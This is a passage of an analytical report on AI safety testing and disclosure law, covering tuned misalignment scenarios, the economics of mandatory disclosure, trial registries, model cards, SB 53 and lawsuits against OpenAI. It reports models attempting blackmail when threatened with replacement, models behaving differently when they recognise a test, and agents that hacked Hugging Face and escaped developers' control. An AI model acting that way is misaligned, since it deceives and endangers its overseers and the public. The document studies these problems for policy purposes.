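Scenarios can also stop being informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), a study of how prompts affect ethical reasoning, reports that its tests of agentic misalignment were saturated under both prompts it compared, so they could not distinguish between the two. Good behaviour in a published scenario is also hard to interpret. A newer model that declines to blackmail Kyle may be safer than its predecessors, but its developer may also have trained it on this famous example, or wording tuned to Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 may not work on it. Llama 4 Maverick also looked safe before a small addition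 to the prompt.

### Which claims survive tuning

If the result is repeatable and the scoring is sound, one tuned scenario is enough to show that a model can attempt blackmail, however many others the testers tried first. Tuned scenarios can also support claims about causes if testers change one factor and leave the rest alone. Anthropic's controls are good evidence that the threat and the conflict of goals led to the blackmail in that scenario.

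Comparisons between models are less reliable. Anthropic tuned its prompts on two Claude models, so the high rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are, if anything, stronger evidence of a widespread problem. But because of that tuning, the rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and 0% for Llama 4 Maverick don't show that Claude Opus 4 is generally more dangerous. Tuning the prompts on Llama might have produced a scenario where Llama had the higher rate.

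Claims about frequency do not survive. The rate of blackmail in use depends on how often a model meets each kind of situation, as well as on what it does there:

rate in use = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the model misbehaves in it)

The 96% is a measure of the second factor in one situation. Over ten million uses, Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail about once if it met that situation once in ten million uses, and about 960 times if it met it once in ten thousand. The study has no information on which frequency is more realistic. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A measured rate can therefore be too low as well as too high.

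A claim that a model does not misbehave is the most vulnerable to tuning. A developer that softens a scenario until the model behaves well has shown only that the model can behave well. To show that it does not misbehave, the developer has to search for bad behaviour and fail to find it, and readers need to know how many drafts of the scenario it tried. If 5% of all plausible drafts would expose a problem, a team that tries 20 independent ones still has a 36% chance of missing it. It would need to try 59 to bring that chance below 5%.

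## Why a duty to disclose can weaken testing

A developer that has to publish its test results can avoid publishing a bad one by not running the test. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mainly for sellers of ordinary goods and medicines. They found that requiring disclosure can leave the public knowing less.

### How buyers read silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with three apples would gain by writing "at least three" on the box, so buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Similarly, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even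 if no law requires it.

This works only if buyers know the seller has counted. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that four developers had disclosed nothing about biological tests, so outsiders could not tell whether those companies had alarming results or no results.

In an invented example, a developer decides whether to test a new AI model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. No one, including the developer, knows which. The model is worth $120 million if a test shows it is safe, but only $60 million if a test shows it is dangerous, because the developer then loses customers and has to pay for stronger safeguards. The test costs $5 million and is always right.

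Suppose disclosure is voluntary and the public expects developers to test. The public then takes silence to mean danger, so a silent developer's model is worth 60. Testing brings in (120 + 60)/2 − 5 = 85 on average, so the developer tests.

The developer can't avoid this by convincing the public that it never tests. If the public believed that, it would value a silent developer's model at the average of 90. The developer could then test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one, for an expected return of (120 + 90)/2 − 5 = 100. Since that is more than the 90 it would get without testing, the public would expect it to test and would stop believing the claim.

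### What a mandate does to silence

Now suppose a law requires developers to publish every result they have. If they obey it, a developer that publishes nothing can't have tested. Its model is worth 90, while testing still brings in 85, so the developer doesn't test.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached this paradoxical result for product quality in general: a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their analysis, as Polinsky and Shavell point out in the working paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006). In the AI example, a free test would bring in 90 under the mandate, the same as no test, so any small cost or inconvenience would deter testing.

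Making a dangerous model worth less does not give the developer a reason to test. If a dangerous model were worth nothing, an untested one would be worth 60 and testing would bring in 55, so the developer would still be better off by 5, the cost of the test, if it did not test.

SB 53 requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which resembles this kind of mandate. But a developer's framework must also cover internal use, which makes it harder for the developer to stop assessing that risk altogether.

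The effect also depends on enforcement. If developers can hide bad results without getting caught, outsiders will be as suspicious of silence as they were before the law, and developers will have the same reason to test. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. If the argument above is right, better verification of results could reduce testing unless the law also required the tests.

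### When the public cannot tell who has tested

In the published version of their paper (2010), Polinsky and Shavell assume that the cost of testing varies from company to company. The public does not know these costs, so under voluntary disclosure it cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing found a danger or never tested.

In the AI example, suppose that half of all developers can test for 5 and the other half cannot test at all. Under voluntary disclosure, every developer that can test does so, and those that find their models dangerous stay silent. For each of them, two other developers are silent because they never tested, so a silent developer's model is worth (90 + 90 + 60)/3 = 80. Developers hiding bad results benefit because the public cannot tell them apart from those that never tested. Developers with safe results, a quarter of the total, disclose them, so the public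 learns that those models are safe. Under a mandate, nobody in this example tests, and the public learns nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell's result is less extreme. A company that knows its product's risk can set a better price, so test results have some value to the company even if it must disclose them. A mandate therefore reduces testing without necessarily ending it, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under a mandate, the public learns about bad results from the tests that companies still run, and it does not wrongly suspect companies that never tested. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, but the extra tests add only good results to the public record.

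For catastrophic risks, that would be a poor trade if the developer did nothing about the dangers it found. But a developer can fix a danger without telling anyone about it. Polinsky and Shavell leave this possibility out, because companies in their analysis choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure are equivalent under this rule. Customers expect full compensation, so the risk does not affect what they will pay, and the company gains nothing by hiding it. The company still wants to know the risk because it must pay for the harm. Under negligence rules, a company that took proper care pays nothing, so a duty to disclose can still weaken testing. The strict liability result assumes that the company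 can pay in full, which it probably could not after the worst catastrophes.

### Developers that already suspect the answer

Shavell's earlier analysis, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concluded that sellers investigate too much when they may keep quiet about what they find, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that this result depends on buyers and sellers knowing equally little at the start, but sellers often know more.

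AI developers almost certainly have some idea of how safe their models are before formal testing, since they use them for months before release. Suppose the public values a model at 120 if tests show it is safe and 60 if they show it is not, and testing costs 5. Half of developers have good early signs and think their model is 80% likely to be safe, while the other half have bad signs and put the chance at 20%. Under a mandate, the confident developers expect 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 103 from testing, so they test. The worried developers expect only 67 from testing. If they are the only ones who stay silent, the public values their models at 72, so they do not test. The untested models are therefore the ones most likely to be dangerous. Under voluntary disclosure, the worried developers would test too, because silence would be worth only 60.

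A regulator that understands this can treat a missing test as a warning sign. Polinsky and Shavell similarly say in a note that if companies start with different beliefs about their products, consumers will infer a higher-than-average risk from a decision not to investigate.

### Registries that deter trials

In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) apply this reasoning to clinical trial registries. In their model, a drug company decides whether to run a trial, which can turn out positive, negative or inconclusive. The company can hide a negative result but cannot forge a positive one. To show that selective publication is a real problem, they cite a study of trials submitted to the US drug regulator, in which favourable results were nearly five times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones.

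The table shows their four main cases for the AI example, assuming the test is inconclusive one time in five. The last column gives the most the developer would pay to test when the public expects it to.

| Rule | Average value if the developer tests, before costs | Value if it does not test | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Compulsory registry of tests | 90 | 90 | 0 |
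| Compulsory registry and a results database | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Voluntary results database only | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Testing brings in 90 on average in every row, because the public is right on average. The rules change only the value of not testing. A compulsory registry raises that value, because an empty registry proves that the developer has not tested. A voluntary results database lowers it, because a developer with an inconclusive result can now show it, so the public takes continued silence as a sign of danger.

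Dahm and colleagues also find that voluntary registries have no effect. A company looks bad if it registers a trial and then publishes nothing, but if it never registers the trial, it appears not to have run one. A voluntary registry of AI evaluations would give developers the same reason not to register.

The zeros in the table assume that a model's value rises linearly with the public's confidence in it. Under a compulsory registry, no trial is worth running unless profits rise faster than confidence does. Dahm and colleagues think this is likely for medicines, since the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs. Something similar could hold for AI if hospitals and governments refused to buy untested models. If an untested model were worth only 75 for that reason, a developer under a mandate would pay up to 15 for a conclusive test.

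The voluntary database works only if readers can judge which companies would have run a trial. Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to a compulsory registry with a database for cases where readers cannot judge this, because it provides information about the drugs people know least about. Readers of AI disclosures are probably closer to the second case, since few of them know which tests a developer could reasonably have run.

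### Sellers who design their own test

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) let the seller choose the test as well. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result. A seller who stays silent can always claim that the test produced no usable result.

One of their reassuring findings is that sellers prefer accurate tests that rarely fail to produce a result. This is because a seller who secretly switches to a more revealing test can publish the good results and stay silent about the bad ones, as before. Buyers expect this, so sellers end up choosing the test that makes silence look worst.

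But sellers want only to distinguish themselves from those who stay silent, so a simple pass or fail is enough, and they set the pass mark too low. In one of the paper's examples, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad and the test fails to give a result 2% of the time. At the pass mark the seller would choose, about 97% of good assets and 82% of bad ones would pass. A pass therefore only raises the chance that the asset is good from 50% to 54%. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a regulator could make prices more informative by imposing a higher pass mark. They also find that sellers with favourable private information may choose a harder test to prove it, so it is a good sign when a developer volunteers for a demanding evaluation.

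### A required test of unknown strength

A law can require a test but may not require a demanding one. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

Suppose every AI developer must run a test and publish the result, but the public cannot see how hard the developer tried. A strong test catches 90% of dangerous models and a weak one catches 20%. Neither raises false alarms, and both are free. DeMarzo and colleagues do not cover this situation, because buyers in their model learn which test produced a disclosed result.

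If the public assumes the test was strong, it thinks a model that passes has a 9% chance of being dangerous and values the model at about 115. The developer then gets 90 on average with the strong test, which 55% of models pass, and 109 with the weak test, which 90% pass, so it chooses the weak test.

The public eventually realizes that the developer is using the weak test. It then puts the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 44%, hardly better than the 50% it started with, and values the model at 93. The weak test is still the developer's best choice, because it brings in 90 and the strong one only 78. A developer that tried harder would find more dangers and get no credit for it. A pass is weak evidence of safety even though everyone complies with the law.

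If developers also have to disclose their elicitation, the weak test loses this advantage, and both tests bring in 90. The developer then has no revenue reason to prefer either test, so it will still choose the weak one if the strong one costs more. To choose the strong test, it would need a reward for strong evidence. If some customers paid an extra 20 for a model with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous, only a model that passed the strong test would qualify. The strong test would then bring in 11 more on average, so the developer would choose it as long as it cost less than 11 extra.

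### How well the assumptions fit AI

Developers need to know what their models can do in order to sell them. A company selling a coding assistant has to measure how well it finds bugs, and the results also indicate how useful it would be to an attacker. If the results are worth more to the product team than the company expects to lose by disclosing them, the company will test even under a mandate. It also wants a high score, which gives it good reason to elicit the ability well. Knowing whether a model could help a beginner produce a pathogen or would evade monitoring has much less commercial value. A disclosure duty is therefore most likely to discourage tests of weapons-related abilities and of bad behaviour.

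The gap between 120 and 60 may also be too large. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that buyers who cannot assess a system's risk cannot adjust what they pay to reflect that risk. If a safe model were worth 92 and a dangerous one 88, a test costing 5 would not be worthwhile whether or not disclosure was mandatory, so a mandate would not deter any testing. SB 53 may add little to the gap. ARI points out that the law does not require a company to mitigate even a substantial catastrophic risk it has identified, although the company's own published framework may commit it to do so.

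Employees may reveal that a test was weak. The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 requires anonymous internal channels for reporting catastrophic risks. According to Gray and Noveroske, lawyers who advise companies on the act, an employee who sues need only show that a violation is more likely than not. The company must then prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

Outsiders can also repeat a test, though *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into their flaws.

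Exposure changes the developer's choice only if it does the developer enough harm. In the hidden-strength example, if the public trusted the test and then learned that it was weak, the value of a pass would fall from 115 to 93. Even if exposure were certain, the developer would get 90 on average, no less than with the strong test. If exposure also led to lawsuits and lost trust that took away another 60, the developer would do better with the strong test once the chance of exposure passed about 24%.

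Finding danger may even bring a developer prestige, since it suggests that the model is powerful or that the company is unusually candid. Anthropic volunteered the blackmail results for its own models, though we can't infer its motive from that. If a dangerous model were worth 110, the advantage of a hidden weak test would shrink from 19 to about 3. If a dangerous model were worth more than a safe one, the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, perhaps by leaving in a loophole that inflates the score.

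### Whether AI developers have tested less

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer dropping or weakening a test because of a reporting duty. This is weak evidence that developers don't do this, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and a company that skipped a test for this reason could easily blame the cost.

Several papers predict that developers will be reluctant, but that is different from observing that they test less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside reviewers if nothing about the review becomes public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will hesitate to disclose stress tests that reveal weak safeguards.

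Developers have also let outsiders look for safety problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that UK and US government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. The developers took part voluntarily, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to publish everything.

Other researchers expect disclosure duties to increase testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists stronger risk management among the purposes of reporting. Casper and colleagues argue that documentation open to outside scrutiny pushes developers towards due diligence, because courts and the public can then judge how well those developers managed the risk.

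Both sides could be right about different laws. In the original example, the developer skips the test because an untested model is worth 90. If a court or regulator treated a missing test as a failure of care, and that lowered the untested model's value below 85, the developer would test. A law that only requires developers to publish existing results does not have this effect.

Even a clear fall in testing would be hard to attribute to disclosure rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition pushes companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety practices, and that pressure would exist without any reporting duty. The evidence would be stronger if, after January 2026, the large developers that SB 53 covers most fully ran fewer tests with no commercial use but continued their product tests, while smaller developers did not change their testing. The comparison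 would be rough, because few smaller companies train models big enough for the law to apply.

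## Whether disclosure rules change conduct or only paperwork

Medicine has had disclosure rules for much longer than AI, so it is the better guide to what such rules change over time, although a drug trial and an AI evaluation differ in many ways. Since 2005, many medical journals have had a policy of publishing a trial only if the researchers registered it before recruiting patients. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026.

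### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had supported all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the result a trial is mainly meant to measure. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

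The US government opened its public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Researchers who register a trial name its primary outcome in advance. Before the registry, they could measure heart attacks, strokes, deaths and blood pressure, then present whichever had improved as the main result. If a trial has an 8% chance of success on each outcome, and the researchers can pick the best of ten independent outcomes afterwards, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. This matches the success rate of the older trials only by coincidence. Real outcomes are related to each other, so it would take more than ten to reach 57%, and nobody knows how often researchers switched.

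By the 2000s doctors also had better standard treatments for heart disease, which left a new drug less room to help. Researchers may also have tested their most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to succeed, which counts against two other explanations. They also found that registered trials were much more likely to show no benefit, but these were also the recent trials, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of better care. Large trials take years, so researchers must have planned many of those published soon after 2000 before the registry existed.

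Registration probably explains some of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

If registration did stop researchers from switching outcomes, readers gained a lot. Suppose half of all new drugs work. A useless drug has a 5% chance of a positive result on an outcome named in advance, but 40% if the researchers can choose among ten. For a drug that works on one of the ten outcomes, the chances might be 80% and 87%. After a positive result, the chance that the drug works is then 94% with registration and 69% without it. A doctor who reads "the drug reduced heart attacks" has much better grounds for believing it if that outcome was registered, even if the trial was otherwise identical.

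Many researchers ignored the journals' policy for years. Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, in *Prospective Registration of Trials*, examined 1,093 rheumatology trials published between 2009 and 2022. Researchers had registered 58.6% of them on time (no later than 30 days after the first patient joined), 29.5% late and 11.9% not at all. The on-time share rose from 2 of 15 trials in 2009 to 112 of 153, or 73.2%, in 2022. Even in journals that publicly support the policy, 16% of the trials published in 2022 lacked timely registration. These figures come from published articles, so they don't show how many trials researchers ran but never published.

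Mongin and colleagues also asked the researchers who had registered late why they had done so. Only 42 of 365 took part, and the most common reason was that they had not known about the requirement. The respondents thought the best remedy would be to link registration to approval by an ethics committee, which can stop a trial from starting. AI developers don't need permission from an ethics committee to run a test or from a journal to publish the result. A registry of AI evaluations would need some other way to make developers register on time.

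### Three drugs that each beat the next

Registration limits what researchers can do with their results, but they still choose the trial's design. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and in 90% of the sponsored trials the overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug. Two doctors judged the overall results from abstracts, without knowing the sponsor, the drugs or the doses.

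The title describes a contradiction, because if olanzapine is better than risperidone and risperidone is better than quetiapine, quetiapine cannot also be better than olanzapine for the same patients.

Two of the researchers then searched the full reports for design features that could have favoured the sponsor. They found possible sources of bias in the doses and how fast doctors raised them, the rules on which patients could join, the statistics and the wording of the results. Without reporting any false numbers, a company could, for example, set the rival drug's dose too low to work well, raise it so quickly that patients suffer side effects, or recruit patients whom the rival drug had already failed to help. Heres and colleagues called most of the features they found subtle. The two who looked for them knew who had paid for each trial, which may have affected what they noticed.

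Withheld results could also produce a figure of 90%. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each company runs fair trials and wins half of them. If each company publishes every win and one loss in nine, its drug will come out ahead in 90% of its published trials. A complete registry would expose the unpublished losses, but it would do much less about a badly chosen dose.

Heres and colleagues' search ended in February 2004, so all 33 sponsored trials predate the journals' 2005 policy. The trials show how strongly sponsors' results can favor their own drugs, but not whether registration changes how sponsors design trials. Registration might have some effect, because if an entry gives the dose of the rival drug, a psychiatrist can object before the first patient takes it. But the sponsor could ignore the objection and still comply with the policy.

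### Choosing a comparison for an AI model

AI developers choose their comparisons too. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart showed a modest improvement on earlier models, but the expert scores make the same results look much more serious. On one test, the experts answered a harder version than the model did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

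OpenAI's report on o3 shows how the format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one correct option, and both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a version in which they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not avoided it. But anyone who relied on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

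Both examples come from documents that are unusually detailed for the industry. The reviewers chose three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and scored each biological and chemical benchmark against the STREAM standard. For most tests, two analysts worked separately before all three reviewers agreed on a score, and the companies had a chance to object. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave all the required information, and for another eight, at least one gave part of it. No developer came close to covering all 16 alone. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 criteria for any one test, some of them only in part.

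None of the three companies described its elicitation in full, gave an example question or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The reviewers suggest that companies may keep elicitation details private because they could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend that such companies give the full details to an independent party, which could then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed best practice.

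### Promises and claims that outsiders cannot check

Safety frameworks have a similar problem, which matters more now that SB 53 makes large developers comply with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall.

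Researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored the companies' written commitments. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and an evaluation that nobody has thought of yet would have to come from that search. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. It is hard to see how a company could break a promise that it "may consider" something. Because the scores are based on written commitments, a company that tests carefully but writes briefly would do badly.

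Two studies looked at individual claims instead of whole documents. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, collected 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Only 38.1% of the claims had good support, 20.1% had none, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% having none. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims by 12 model creators and found that a reader could directly verify 21% of them using only the information released with each claim. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, missing details about the test procedure, and lack of access to the material needed to repeat the test.

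The two percentages measure different things, and 61 claims is a small sample. Neither study found that the remaining claims were false. A developer may well have run a good test and described it badly, but a reader cannot tell that from a bad test.

Public agencies that buy AI have tried asking vendors for the information directly. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to AI vendors. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the 39 forms, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset. Vendors did much better at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score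 on that.

The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated the registry as free advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers, although many agencies lack the expertise to do so.

These vendors sell chatbots and permit-processing tools to city governments. Their forms and the three model reports were all voluntary, so this evidence shows what companies write when no law can penalise them for leaving things out. It is useful for identifying what a law would have to change, but it is weak evidence of how a large developer would respond to a $1 million fine.

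### After SB 53 took effect

No published study appears to compare system cards from before and after January 2026. The spring 2025 scores would make a good baseline, since someone could score newer reports against the same criteria. An improvement would not prove that the law had worked, because the reviewers already had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. The evidence would be stronger if companies that had published little before the law improved more than the three that had published most. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards are no longer minor supplements to technical papers and now help make developers publicly answerable for their models. This describes the cards' purpose, which developers gave them before any state required it.

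The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

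OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that its framework was ambiguously worded and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

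This dispute depended on OpenAI's earlier choice of how to measure autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had chosen a different substitute test, its framework might have required the extra safeguards even as OpenAI interpreted it. Outsiders could find this weakness from the published documents, but SB 53 gave them no way to make OpenAI use a better test.

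A much larger case followed in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. The company responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

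California's suit against OpenAI does not fully support either side of the argument over whether disclosure rules are theatre. It shows that a company's published statements can become part of a court case. But California also claims that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. If this is right, a state investigation revealed what the public documents had not. Many of these incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty, since three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Reuters) describes claims under consumer protection law and for public nuisance, which have a legal basis older than SB 53 and which California could have brought without any AI disclosure law.

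### The case that disclosure is theatre

The critics' case begins with how the laws came about and does not depend on developers lying. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for matching existing voluntary practices, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company that already published a framework and system cards could comply without running any new tests.

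The developer also writes the standard that the state will judge it by. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 sets a very low floor. He says a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and be honest about it, and can change the plan when it needs to. SaferAI's researchers lend this some support, having found that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

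*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three gaps that can make a disclosure rule merely symbolic. It is about training data, but the gaps apply just as well to evaluations:

- The rule asks for information that does not serve its stated goal.
- Nobody makes companies comply in practice.
- Companies publish the information, but developers carry on as before and the public understands no more.

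The hypothetical developer's 18% result could fall into the first and third gaps, because SB 53 does not require developers to report the number of attempts per task, and readers may keep believing the model is weak.

A disclosure law may also take the place of a stronger one. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but SB 53 dropped that requirement. Legislators who believe published reports have dealt with the problem have less reason to return to it.

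The weakest part of this case is the claim that developers were already doing what the laws require. That was true of the leading companies, but the STREAM comparison mentions that in spring 2025 some others had not published a model report for their most important model. If SB 53 applies in full to such a company, the company may have to start assessing risks to have something to report.

### The case that disclosure works

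State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defends it as supporting both innovation and transparency. Anthropic called the law's approach "trust-but-verify". In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, but took opposition from companies such as OpenAI as a sign that it was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Opposition is weak evidence that the law changes conduct, since companies also oppose rules that only cost them money.

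Disclosure creates statements that someone can prove false. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns companies that what they write under AI laws will be read alongside their investor presentations, earnings calls and marketing. If the statements differ, the company could face claims under the AI law as well as securities, fraud or consumer protection law.

This could be a useful check on weak elicitation. Suppose the invented developer reports in its system card that the model completed 18% of intrusion tasks, while its sales team tells banks that it finds flaws as well as a professional. Finding flaws is different from carrying out an intrusion, so both statements could be true. But a lawyer would want to know why the sales team got so much more out of the model than the safety team did. To avoid that question, the company would have to elicit the model's capabilities equally well in both cases,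 or make more modest sales claims.

Disclosure also lets readers compare documents over time. SaferAI's researchers needed the earlier versions to see that companies had weakened their commitments. They argue that public scores can encourage companies to improve, because a poor reputation makes it harder to attract staff. Critics also rely on published commitments. The Midas Project could not have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework if OpenAI had not published it.

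Another argument is that disclosure prepares the way for stricter rules. Wiener predicted in February that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, but they were proposed again sooner. In November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and shortening the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presented the recommendations as an extension of the existing framework.

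OpenAI changed its position too. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, pointed out that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he thought the rules might still be necessary.

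Disclosure duties probably did not cause either change. Newsom convened the panel after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies, and OpenAI made its request a month after learning that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did make the panel's work easier, because the panel could shorten existing deadlines and extend existing protections instead of writing a law from nothing. But it took a public disaster, which the required reports had not prevented, to create the demand for stricter rules.

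### Whether liability makes companies say less

The two sides' most useful disagreement is about how companies respond to legal risk. A company that can be held liable for false statements has a reason to make its statements true, but it can also reduce its risk by making them vague. "We tested the model appropriately" is much harder to disprove than "we allowed ten attempts per task", and readers learn almost nothing from it.

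Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer affect what vendors are willing to share. They think the forms work best as the start of a conversation. One privacy specialist at a city agency described a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency and knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". A company that expects its answers to appear in a lawsuit will probably be less open.

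A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for specific facts. If the law requires a company to report the number of attempts, the company cannot answer "appropriate". This works for facts that every test has, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. It works less well for judgements, such as why the company thinks its substitute tests capture long-range autonomy. A private conversation with an expert regulator may get a better answer about those judgements than a public form, though the public then has to trust the regulator.

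### Applying the two conditions

A rule is mere paperwork only if it changes neither what developers do nor what informed readers have good reason to believe. Trial registration is probably more than paperwork because it affects what readers can conclude. Even if every company designed its trials exactly as before, a positive result on an outcome named in advance is better evidence than one on an outcome chosen later. But a sponsor can still register a trial that uses a poor dose of the rival drug.

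For SB 53, the first condition may well hold so far at the leading companies. There is no public evidence that any of them has built a test, tried harder to elicit a capability or added a safeguard because of the law. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face gave it ample reason to do that even without the law.

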